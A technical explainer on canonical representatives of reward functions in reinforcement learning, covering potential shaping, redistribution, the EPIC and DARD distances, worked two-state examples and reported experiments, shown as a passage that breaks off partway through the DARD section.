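# Canonical representatives of reward functions: removing shaping and scale to compare and read rewards

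## Different rewards that rank policies the same way

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function sets the reward for every step the program can take. For a board game, this function is easy to write, such as one point for a win and nothing for anything else. For most tasks outside games, nobody knows how to write it, so researchers fit a reward function to data, such as an expert's demonstrations or people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours. They may then want to compare the learned function with a known true reward or with one learned by another method, or just read it to find out what it rewards.

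The numbers in a reward function are a poor guide to how it ranks policies, because infinitely many other reward functions with quite different numbers rank all policies the same way. A canonicalization picks one standard member from each family of interchangeable rewards, so that people compare and read only the standard members. Several such rules exist, and they differ in which rewards they treat as interchangeable and which member they pick.

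### States, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Its transition probabilities, also called the dynamics, give the chance of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. Its reward function R(s,a,s') gives the number the agent receives for that transition. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The theory below assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

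A run of the process is an endless sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. Its return is the discounted sum

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected return from s onwards under π. It satisfies the Bellman equation, V^π(s) = E[R(s,A,S') + γV^π(S')], so the value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The policy's score, J(π), is the average of V^π over the starting states. The policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by J, and an optimal policy is one with the highest J.

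An example with two states, x and y, is enough to show most of what matters. The agent can "stay", which always leaves it where it is, or "switch", which moves it to the other state half the time and otherwise leaves it in place. The discount factor γ is ½, and the agent starts in x or y with equal probability. The reward R is 1 for any move from x to y and 0 for every other transition, whatever the action. With the transitions in the order (x→x, x→y, y→x, y→y), R = (0, 1, 0, 0).

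We can score any policy here by hand with the Bellman equation. For the policy that always switches, V(x) = ½ + ¼V(x) + ¼V(y) and V(y) = ¼V(x) + ¼V(y), which gives V(x) = ¾, V(y) = ¼ and a score of ½. A policy that switches in x but stays in y earns a single point if it starts in x and then stays in y, so V(x) = ⅔. It earns nothing if it starts in y, so its score is ⅓. Any policy that always stays in x earns nothing.

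### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, wanted to speed up learning. A common way to do this is to give the agent small extra rewards along the way, so that it doesn't have to find a distant goal by luck, but these rewards can easily backfire. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at a goal. If each move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, riding in a circle becomes better than arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whom Klassen quotes, had this problem in practice when they rewarded an agent for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

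The cure is to make the agent hand the bonus back when it retreats. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward of each transition the term

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. Along a run of n steps the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the last potential term vanishes, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's score by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states, and the ranking cannot change. The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and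 Gleave (2022) formalize the resemblance to physics that the word "potential" suggests. The shaping term behaves like the gradient of a potential, and its discounted sum along a path depends only on where the path begins and ends, as with work done against gravity.

Take Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2 in the two-state world. The shaping term is 0 for x→x, ½·2 − 0 = 1 for x→y, 0 − 2 = −2 for y→x, and ½·2 − 2 = −1 for y→y. Adding it to R gives (0, 2, −2, −1). To someone reading those numbers, the designer seems to have wanted the agent punished for being in y and punished harder for leaving it. R has nothing of the kind in it. Yet the two agree on every comparison between policies:

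| Action in x | Action in y | Score under R | Score under the shaped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| switch | switch | ½ | −½ |
| switch | stay | ⅓ | −⅔ |
| stay | switch | 0 | −1 |
| stay | stay | 0 | −1 |

The gap is 1 in every row, the average of Φ(x) and Φ(y). In a single run, the gap is Φ at the starting state. A run that alternates x, y, x, y, … earns 1, 0, 1, 0, … under R and 2, −2, 2, −2, … under the shaped copy. Both returns are 4/3, because Φ(x) = 0. The same alternation starting from y returns 2/3 under R and −4/3 under the shaped copy, which is lower by Φ(y) = 2.

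Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ(s) = c/(γ − 1) in all states. For example, with γ = ½, a potential of −2 everywhere raises every reward by 1. So the absolute level of a reward carries no information about which policy is better, at least in endless runs with discounting.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, no term other than potential shaping is safe to add. As Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) restate it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, for any term that is not potential shaping, there is some reward and some set of dynamics for which adding the term leaves none of the original optimal policies optimal. The theorem concerns terms that must be safe to add to every reward, so particular pairs of rewards can still agree in every environment without one being a shaped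 version of the other. Jenner and colleagues later showed that shaping remains the only safe addition even when certain transitions are known to be impossible, provided that whenever two different states can follow a given state, two different actions can lead to them.

### Scale and next-state redistribution

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every policy's score by that constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative constant reverses the ranking, and zero makes all policies tie.

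Once the dynamics are known, another harmless change is possible. Since J is an expected value, it depends on the reward for a state and action only through the expected reward over the possible next states. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, introduced S'-redistribution (more plainly, next-state redistribution), which moves reward between the possible next states of one state and action while keeping this expectation fixed. It also allows any change to the reward of a transition that never happens.

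Switching from x pays 0 when the attempt fails and 1 when it succeeds, ½ on average. Swap the two, so that failure pays 1 and success pays 0, and the average is still ½:

| State and action | Next state | Probability | R | Shaped copy | Redistributed copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, stay | x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x, stay | y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x, switch | x | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x, switch | y | ½ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
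| y, stay | x | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| y, stay | y | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| y, switch | x | ½ | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| y, switch | y | ½ | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The redistributed copy rewards the agent when "switch" fails to move it out of x. That sounds like the opposite of R, but it gives every policy exactly the same score as R. The swap must apply only to "switch". If the transition x→x gave a reward of 1 under both actions, an agent could stay in x and collect that reward at every step. The full table therefore needs eight rows, one for each combination of state, action and next state, although four numbers were enough to write down R and its shaped copy. The entry for reaching y by choosing to stay in x could be a million without affecting any policy's score, because that transition never happens.

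Unlike shaping, redistribution depends on the dynamics. If someone repairs the switch so that it always works, R gives a full point for each departure from x, while the redistributed copy gives nothing under any policy, so the two no longer rank policies the same way. The shaped copy still agrees with R. Whether to treat redistributed rewards as the same therefore depends on whether the reward will stay in the environment where someone examined it.

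### What equal ranking amounts to

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that, for fixed dynamics and a fixed discount, two rewards rank policies the same way if and only if some combination of shaping, positive scaling and redistribution turns one into the other. The three transformations can come in any order. If two rewards rank policies the same way for one starting distribution from which the agent can reach every state, they do so for every such distribution.

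One direction of the theorem follows from material already covered. For the converse, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the occupancy measure of a policy, which lists, for each transition, the expected number of times the policy makes it, with later visits discounted. J(π) is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for its transition, so J is linear in the occupancy measure. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid region of a flat space. Two linear functions that order all the points of such a region identically must be related by J₂ = cJ₁ + k, with c positive. Scaling the reward accounts for c, and shifting it by a constant, which is a kind of shaping, accounts for k. The remaining case is pairs of rewards that give every policy the same score. The proof counts dimensions to show that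 redistribution and shaping together produce every such pair.

Ranking all policies the same way is a stricter standard than having the same best policy. For example, the reward (0, 1, 1, 0) gives 1 for any move, in either direction. Always switching is the unique optimum under this reward, as it is under R. But the policy that stays in x and switches in y scores ⅓ here, level with the policy that does the reverse, whereas under R it scored 0 and came joint last. An agent that finds the best policy will behave identically under the two rewards, but one that gets only part of the way there, as trained agents generally do, may behave differently. This seems a good reason to use the ordering as the default test of whether two rewards are the same, as the papers on reward distances from 2023 onwards do.

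The dimension count is worth doing explicitly, because it says how much of a reward function is real. A reward in the two-state world is eight numbers. Redistribution can alter one number freely for each of the four pairs of state and action, with the other number adjusting to keep the expectation fixed. So four of the eight go, and what is left is the four expected rewards. Shaping removes two more, one for the potential of each state. There is no double counting, since redistribution leaves every value function unchanged while shaping changes V^π by −Φ, so the only reward that is both is zero. Two numbers survive. In general the sum is

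|S||A||S| − |S||A|(|S| − 1) − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 40,000 entries and 300 dimensions that bear on the ranking. Fixing the scale takes away one more.

In the example, the two surviving numbers are the advantages of trying to switch from x and from y, relative to the policy that always stays. An action's advantage is what the agent gains by taking it once and then returning to a given policy, compared with following that policy throughout. Potential shaping does not change advantages. Under R, one attempt to switch gains ½ on average from x and nothing from y, so the pair is (½, 0). Under the shaped copy, an attempt from x has expected reward 1 but a half chance of ending in y, where staying forever is worth −2. After discounting, that chance subtracts ½, which leaves ½, and the same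 calculation for y gives 0. The redistributed copy also gives (½, 0). Tripling R gives (3/2, 0), an arrow in the same direction, and negating R gives (−½, 0), an arrow in the opposite direction. The reward for any move gives (½, ½). In this world, two rewards rank policies the same way exactly when their arrows point in the same direction, or when both arrows have length zero and every policy ties.

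### Distance, and choosing a representative

Euclidean distance, the obvious way to compare two reward functions, places R closer to its negation, which reverses every preference, than to its shaped copy, which preserves them all. Each reward function here is a point in eight dimensions. R and its shaped copy differ by 0, 1, −2 and −1 on the four moves, once for each action, so the distance between them is √12, about 3.5. R and its negation differ by 2 in two entries, so the distance is √8, about 2.8.

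This does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by a large constant can move it arbitrarily far away without changing how it ranks policies. Shrinking a reward and its negation towards zero brings them arbitrarily close together, although they still rank policies in opposite orders (unless all policies tie). Skalse and Abate (2024) criticise earlier work by Hong and colleagues on inferring rewards from behaviour for measuring error by this kind of distance.

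A better distance has to be zero between rewards that are different but equivalent. An ordinary metric is zero only between identical objects, so Gleave and colleagues ask for a pseudometric, which may also be zero between distinct ones. Like a metric, a pseudometric is never negative, is zero from any object to itself, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality helps when the true reward is hard to evaluate. One can build a stand-in that is easier to evaluate and lies within ε of the true reward, then measure candidates against it. A candidate's distance to the true reward is at most ε more than its distance to the stand-in. Being a pseudometric is not enough, since the function that returns zero for every pair is one too. A useful distance must also limit regret, the return lost by following a policy that the wrong reward favours.

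Canonical representatives are the standard way to build such a distance. They work like reduced fractions: 2/4 and 3/6 are the same number because both reduce to 1/2. For rewards, one first states which transformations count as harmless, and these divide all rewards into equivalence classes. A canonicalization then maps every reward in a class to one chosen member of that class, its canonical representative, so two rewards have the same output exactly when they are equivalent. Any metric on the outputs therefore gives a pseudometric on the original rewards, which is zero within a class and positive between classes. Skalse and colleagues, in the STARC paper, also require the map to be linear. They treat rewards as equivalent if they differ by shaping, redistribution or both, and handle scale in a separate step. Gleave and colleagues canonicalize only shaping.

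A crude canonicalization for shaping alone in the two-state world is to require that the reward for staying put be zero. Shaping changes the reward for staying in s by (γ − 1)Φ(s), so this requirement fixes the potential at Φ(s) = R(s, stay, s)/(1 − γ), which here is twice the reward for staying. For the shaped copy (0, 2, −2, −1), this gives Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = −2, and adding the resulting terms 0, −1, 2 and 1 recovers (0, 1, 0, 0). The rule leaves both R and the redistributed copy unchanged, so it counts them as different rewards. The rule is a valid definition, but it is fragile when applied to learned rewards because the whole correction for a state depends on one entry. An error of 0.1 in the reward for staying in y changes Φ(y) by 0.2, which changes every other entry that involves y. This is a good reason to base the correction on an average over many transitions instead.

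## Averaging over a chosen state distribution: the EPIC canonical form

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), introduced by Gleave and colleagues, was the first method to measure the distance between two reward functions directly, without training a policy on either. It first canonicalizes each reward, using averages over many transitions to remove potential shaping, and then correlates the results, which removes scale.

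### The formula and why shaping cancels

Whoever uses EPIC first picks a state distribution D_S and an action distribution D_A. Let S and S' be two independent draws from D_S, and let A be a draw from D_A. The canonical form of a reward R is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')].

The lower-case letters stand for the transition under correction, and the expectation averages over the capitals. Two abbreviations make the formula easier to read. Write m(s) for E[R(s,A,S')], the average outgoing reward of state s, and M for the average of m over D_S. Then

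C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

The formula adds the discounted average outgoing reward of the next state and subtracts the average outgoing reward of the current state. These two terms are potential shaping with m as the potential. The last term is a constant, and adding a constant is also potential shaping when γ is below 1. So C(R) differs from R only by potential shaping, the one transformation that defines the equivalence class here.

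The averages draw the next state from D_S regardless of the action, so they include transitions that cannot happen in the environment. Gleave and colleagues did this because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible where people later deploy the agent. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward is often inaccurate on such transitions because they lie outside its training data.

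To see that shaping cancels, add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R, and write b for the average of Φ over D_S. The average outgoing reward of s becomes m(s) + γb − Φ(s), and the overall average becomes M + γb − b. The correction γm(s') − m(s) − γM therefore changes by

γ(γb − Φ(s')) − (γb − Φ(s)) − γ(γb − b) = Φ(s) − γΦ(s').

This is the negative of the added shaping, so the reward and its shaped copy have the same canonical form. The proof works for any D_S and D_A, provided S and S' have the same distribution. If their distributions differ, a residue of γ(E[Φ(S)] − E[Φ(S')]) remains, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows. The residue is the same for every transition, so it doesn't affect a correlation, but the two rewards no longer have the same canonical form.

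### Which member of the class it selects

The average of C(R) over the transitions out of a state s, with actions drawn from D_A and next states from D_S, is m(s) + γM − m(s) − γM = 0. In the slides for their conference talk, Gleave and colleagues use this property to define the canonical reward as the shaped version of R whose mean reward for leaving any state is zero.

Only one member of each class has this property. If two members had it, and Ψ were the potential that turns one into the other, the shaping term would have to average to zero out of every state, so Ψ(s) = γE[Ψ(S')] for all s. The right-hand side does not depend on s, so Ψ is a constant c with c = γc. Since γ is below 1, c is zero and the two members are the same. EPIC's first stage is therefore a canonicalization in the strict sense for classes defined by potential shaping alone.

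The formula simplifies when the reward depends on only one state. If R depends only on the next state, every state has the same average outgoing reward, and the formula subtracts the mean of R. If R depends only on the current state, then m(s) = R(s), and the canonical form is γR(s') minus a constant. The agent then receives the reward for a state, discounted by γ, on arriving there instead of one step later. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes use of the next-state case. It uses the image-and-text model CLIP to score a robot's camera images by how well they match a written description of the task, and compares these scores with a true reward of 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere. Since both rewards depend only on the state reached, the EPIC distance depends only on the correlation between the original rewards.

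### A value function in an imagined environment

The potential in EPIC looks like an arbitrary average, but a little algebra turns it into a value function. Imagine an environment in which the next state is always a fresh draw from D_S, whatever the agent does, and a policy that picks its actions from D_A. The Bellman equation for that policy is

V(s) = m(s) + γE[V(S')].

Averaging both sides over D_S gives E[V] = M + γE[V], so E[V] = M/(1 − γ) and V(s) = m(s) + γM/(1 − γ). Now shape R with this V as the potential. The constant parts of γV(s') − V(s) add up to (γ − 1)γM/(1 − γ), which is −γM, so

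R(s,a,s') + γV(s') − V(s) = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM = C(R)(s,a,s').

Each entry of the canonical form is thus the reward for the transition plus the discounted value of the state reached, minus the value of the state left behind, with both values taken from the imagined environment. A positive entry means the transition is better than the average one from its starting state in that environment, where the agent jumps between states at random.

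The proof that shaping cancels does not require the imagined environment to resemble the real one. Skalse and colleagues similarly observe that a later construction, which also shapes with a value function, can take its values from an environment entirely distinct from the one where the agent trains.

### The two-state example

If R = (0, 1, 0, 0) and D_S is uniform, a transition from x has reward 0 or 1 with equal probability, so m(x) = ½. Every transition from y has reward 0, so m(y) = 0 and M = ¼. The canonical form's entry for x→y is 1 + ½·0 − ½ − ½·¼ = 3/8.

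The shaped copy (0, 2, −2, −1) has quite different averages, m(x) = 1, m(y) = −3/2 and M = −¼, but its entry for x→y is 2 − ¾ − 1 + 1/8 = 3/8, as before. The other three entries also agree. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a state distribution that puts a tenth of its weight on y.

| Transition | R | Shaped copy | Canonical form of both, uniform D_S | Canonical form of both, D_S(y) = 0.1 |
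|---|---|---|---|---|
| x→x | 0 | 0 | −3/8 | −0.095 |
| x→y | 1 | 2 | 3/8 | 0.855 |
| y→x | 0 | −2 | 1/8 | 0.005 |
| y→y | 0 | −1 | −1/8 | −0.045 |

With uniform D_S, the agent can reproduce the imagined environment by always choosing "switch", which leads to x or y with equal probability from either state. The imagined values are therefore those of this policy, V(x) = ¾ and V(y) = ¼. Shaping R with them gives the fourth column. For D_S(y) = 0.1, the values are 0.19 and 0.09, but no action in the real environment leads to y with probability 0.1.

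The redistributed copy of R, which rewards failed attempts to leave x instead of successful ones, has a different canonical form. With uniform D_S and D_A, the copy has the same averages as R, but its canonical entries for switching from x are 5/8 for landing in x and −5/8 for landing in y. The corresponding entries for R are −3/8 and 3/8. EPIC does not use the dynamics, so it cannot treat these two rewards as equivalent.

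### What the choice of state distribution changes

Both canonical columns in the table are correct, and each is a shaped version of the other. The last column shows a reward almost entirely for moving from x to y, while the uniform column also shows an equally large penalty for failing to leave x and a small bonus for going back there. The penalty and bonus come from the choice of D_S, so they add no information about the task. For the same reason, two rewards are comparable only if their canonical forms use the same D_S and D_A.

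As the weight on y shrinks to zero, the canonical form approaches R. With all the weight on x, the rule requires the reward for moving into x, averaged over actions, to be zero, and R already satisfies this. This rule is about as fragile as one that sets the reward for staying put to zero.

Gleave and colleagues measured this fragility exactly. Suppose the reward for one transition, from state p by action u to state q, is wrong by a positive amount λ. They proved that the largest resulting change in the shaping that EPIC applies is

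λ(1 + γD_S(p)) · D_A(u) · D_S(q).

In the two-state world with uniform distributions, an error of 0.1 in the reward for staying in y changes the correction by at most 0.1 × 1.25 × ½ × ½, or about 0.03. Under the rule about staying put, the same error changed some corrections by 0.2. With 100 states and 4 actions, one wrong entry changes the correction by only about a four-hundredth of the error. If D_S and D_A put all their weight on the faulty transition, the correction changes by 1 + γ times the error. This is why the advice is to give both distributions broad support, so that no single transition matters much.

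Even a uniform distribution, an obvious way to follow that advice, is not fully neutral. Jenner and colleagues point out that in a continuous space, what counts as uniform depends on how one parameterizes the states and actions. If a robot's state includes its speed, for example, a distribution that is uniform in speed is not uniform in kinetic energy. They argue that, for this reason, anyone who canonicalizes rewards should state the weights.

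### From canonical form to distance

For the second stage, EPIC uses the Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for perfect opposition. The Pearson distance between two random variables X and Y is

D_ρ(X,Y) = √((1 − ρ(X,Y))/2).

The distance is 0 when the correlation is 1, about 0.71 when the correlation is 0, and 1 when the correlation is −1. Multiplying either variable by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the distance unchanged. The distance equals half the root-mean-square difference between the two variables after each is shifted to mean zero and scaled to unit variance, which is why it obeys the triangle inequality.

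The EPIC distance between rewards R₁ and R₂ is the Pearson distance between C(R₁)(S,A,S') and C(R₂)(S,A,S'), where the transition (S,A,S') is drawn from a coverage distribution D. Unlike the draws inside the canonicalization, this one can follow the environment's dynamics, so that S' is a state that action A can lead to from S. Equivalent rewards are at distance zero whichever distributions are chosen, but all other distances depend on the choice. Skalse and colleagues note that using one distribution for the averages and an unrelated one for the correlation breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results.

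The reward (0, 1, 1, 0), which gives 1 for a move between x and y in either direction, shows how much the distances can vary. It differs from R only in also rewarding the move from y to x.

| D_S in the canonical form | Coverage distribution | EPIC distance from R to the reward for any move |
|---|---|---|
| uniform | all transitions equally likely | 0.23 |
| D_S(y) = 0.1 | all transitions equally likely | 0.15 |
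| D_S(y) = 0.1 | both states drawn independently from D_S | 0.06 |

Each reward induces the same policy ordering in all three rows. The distance shrinks because the rewards differ only in the value assigned to leaving y, and the lower rows give that difference less weight. A reported EPIC distance therefore means little without the distributions used to compute it.

Under uniform distributions, EPIC places the redistributed copy 0.76 from R, much further than the reward for any move. Yet of the two, only the redistributed copy ranks every policy in this environment exactly as R does. EPIC is designed to give one distance for all dynamics, and the redistributed copy agrees with R only under this environment's dynamics.

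In all but small environments nobody can compute the averages exactly. Gleave and colleagues estimate them from two batches of samples, N_V transitions from the coverage distribution and N_M pairs of a state x and an action u from D_S and D_A. For each transition (s,a,s') in the first batch, they compute

R(s,a,s') + (γ/N_M) Σ R(s',u,x) − (1/N_M) Σ R(s,u,x),

where each sum runs over the second batch and its states serve as the next states. They drop the constant term because correlation ignores it. Estimating it as well, with the double sum that Nyanhongo and colleagues write out, would take another N_M² reward evaluations on top of roughly N_V·N_M. The main experiments used 32,768 samples in each batch, or about a billion evaluations per run.

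Far smaller batches can be enough. In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) computed the averages from 1,024 samples drawn uniformly from a robot's workspace. The robot had learned many skills, each with its own reward, and they picked the skill whose reward had the smallest EPIC distance to the reward for a new task. On a simulated reaching task, this choice scored 95.9 without further training. Trying ten random skills in the environment and keeping the best scored 85.0, and a grid search, also run in the environment, scored 97.3. They warn that samples far from anything encountered in the skills' training can make the estimate less accurate.

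### The first experiments

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in 2020, first on hand-written rewards whose equivalences they knew. In a three-by-three grid, the EPIC distance between a sparse reward and a dense one was 0 because the dense reward was a rescaled and shaped version of the sparse one, although the two looked unrelated. Two other rewards, "Path" and "Cliff", were 0.27 apart although they have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, the best policy for "Cliff" takes a detour along the top row, where the penalty is 1, to avoid the risk of falling into a cell with a penalty of 4. An evaluator who trained a policy only in the grid without slipping could have concluded that the two rewards were the same.

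No established method existed to compare EPIC with, so the EPIC paper introduced two. One of them, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), is the Pearson distance between the returns that two rewards give to the same episodes. Shaping lowers an episode's return by the potential of its starting state, so shaping leaves ERC unchanged only if all episodes start in the same state. In the two-state world, episodes can start in either state. If both rewards are shaped with a huge potential on y, both returns depend almost entirely on the starting state, and the ERC distance falls towards 0 whatever the original rewards were. If the two potentials have opposite signs, the distance rises towards 1.

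Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) compares two rewards without canonical representatives, by searching one reward's class for the member closest to the other reward. It cannot search both classes at once, because shrinking both rewards would bring any two classes arbitrarily close together. NPEC therefore holds the second reward fixed and divides the result by that reward's distance from the class of the zero reward. This makes NPEC asymmetric, so in an undiscounted example with two states and no movement, the rewards (0, 2) and (1, 1) are ½ apart in one direction and 1 apart in the other. Outside small environments, the search also needs gradient descent, which may stop before reaching the nearest point.

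Both problems appeared in PointMass, a task where the agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. EPIC's estimates were below 0.001 for equivalent pairs of rewards, but for one such pair NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.023 wide. NPEC ran for more than eight hours and had intervals up to 0.32 wide. Training policies on the rewards took about four hours.

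ERC did better in one comparison, between running and backflipping rewards in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflipping reward, which is the distance between uncorrelated rewards. ERC gave lower distances when the two rewards favoured the same direction of travel, a real similarity that EPIC's distances did not reflect.

### Coverage and the Mirage reward

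Learned rewards were a harder test, and this time Gleave and colleagues varied the coverage distribution. In PointMaze, a simulated point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned its reward in four ways: by regression on labelled rewards, from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, and with two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which fits a reward to expert demonstrations while training a policy to imitate them. The coverage transitions came from a random policy, an expert, or a mixture that switched between the two. D_S and D_A came from the same data, so they varied too. They also designed a fifth reward, "Mirage", to be identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it was higher than at the goal.

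The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward in thousandths, followed by the true return of policies trained on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
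| Comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the EPIC distance varied less than twofold across the three distributions, and the ranking never changed. The baselines, NPEC and ERC, varied more. Under random coverage, the NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the reward learned from comparisons, but under expert coverage it was only twice as large. For ERC, the ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5. The EPIC distances also separated the rewards that trained good policies from those that did not, even in the maze with the moved wall.

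The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. New policies trained on the finished rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues infer that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the first policies made but poor elsewhere. A coverage distribution limited to those transitions could have hidden the problem.

A poorly chosen coverage distribution can make a bad reward look good, as happened with Mirage. Policies trained on Mirage were among the worst in the table, yet under expert coverage its estimated distance from the true reward was 0.05 thousandths, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. Under random coverage the estimate was 17.0 thousandths (confidence interval 3.5 to 35), still lower than that of any learned reward. Only the mixture gave a large distance, 397 thousandths, because the expert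 took the agent around the wall and the random actions then made it stray from the path to the goal. The regret bound that Gleave and colleagues proved for EPIC similarly requires the coverage distribution to include the transitions that the optimal policies make.

They generally advise covering plausible transitions broadly. Coverage that is too narrow overestimates similarity, while very broad coverage underestimates it because many samples are impossible jumps. When they drew states and next states independently from a normal distribution, the distance for the regression reward rose to 0.398, although that reward trained near-expert policies. The same distribution gave Mirage a distance of only 0.06, presumably because so few samples fell near the mirage state. Confining a random policy to a small square away from the goal moved the regression reward from first to third among the four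 learned rewards. Data from a policy that headed for the wrong corner swapped the ranks of the two AIRL rewards. The paper's text mentions only one change in ranking under these deliberately bad distributions, but the figures in its appendix show both.

The mixture revealed the flaw in Mirage because it happened to include states where the flaw shows, and the people who chose the mixture already knew the flaw existed. Someone evaluating a real learned reward doesn't have that knowledge. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports EPIC distances under two coverage distributions, one uniform over feasible transitions and one from an expert, so readers can check whether a result depends on the choice. Agreement between two distributions is still weak evidence that a reward is good, since random and expert coverage both ranked Mirage above every learned reward.

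## Using only transitions that can happen: DARD and sparse data

Even when EPIC compares rewards over a broad, plausible distribution of transitions, the averages in its canonical form still pair each state with an independently drawn next state. In most environments, nearly all of these pairs are impossible transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues give the example of a 10×10 grid, which has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of the corresponding transitions. Under a uniform state distribution, at least 96% of EPIC's draws are therefore transitions the agent can never make.

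Evaluating impossible transitions does little harm when the reward is hand-written, because the formula defines a value for every transition. A learned reward is usually a neural network fitted to transitions that occurred, so its values for impossible ones are unreliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The network's output for that jump is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC averages such outputs into the correction for every transition that begins or ends in the state where the jump starts.

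Gleave and colleagues included these jumps on purpose. Wulfe and colleagues accept that, when the dynamics are unknown, it could be justified to treat two rewards as different even if they differ only on such transitions. Their method, DARD, is for environments whose dynamics are known and unlikely to change, as in many physical tasks.

### The DARD transformation

Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps the structure of EPIC and changes the source of the next states. It needs a transition model T, which can be a simulator or a learned predictor. To correct the transition from s to s', draw an action from D_A and let the model supply a next state S' from s. Then draw another action and let the model supply a next state S'' from s'. The transformed reward is

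C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')].

The distance between two rewards is again the Pearson distance between their transformed versions over a coverage distribution.

To see that shaping cancels, add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R. Inside the expectation, the four terms of the formula change by

- γΦ(s') − Φ(s),
- γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(s'),
- Φ(s) − γΦ(S'),
- γΦ(S') − γ²Φ(S'').

These add up to zero as long as S' has the same distribution in both places where it appears, and likewise S'', even if the transition model is wrong. So a bad model cannot make DARD assign a nonzero distance between a reward and its shaped copy, though it can distort the distance between rewards that really differ.

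The last term uses the reward for a transition from S' to S'', but the model generated S'' as a successor of s', not of S'. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that such transitions are not quite realistic, but argue that they are still much closer to the training data than EPIC's.

In the two-state world, suppose the agent picks "stay" or "switch" with equal probability. From x, the next state is then x with probability ¾ and y with probability ¼, and from y these probabilities are swapped. The average outgoing reward is ¼ for x and 0 for y. Since R is 1 for x→y and 0 otherwise, the last average is the probability that S' is x times the probability that S'' is y. For the transition x→y this is ¾ × ¾ = 9/16, so the entry is 1 + 0 − ¼ − ½·9/16 = 0.46875. The table gives the other entries and the result of transforming the output a second time.

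| Transition | R | DARD, applied once | DARD, applied twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x→x | 0 | −0.21875 | −0.184 |
| x→y | 1 | 0.46875 | 0.387 |
| y→x | 0 | 0.09375 | 0.105 |
| y→y | 0 | −0.09375 | −0.090 |

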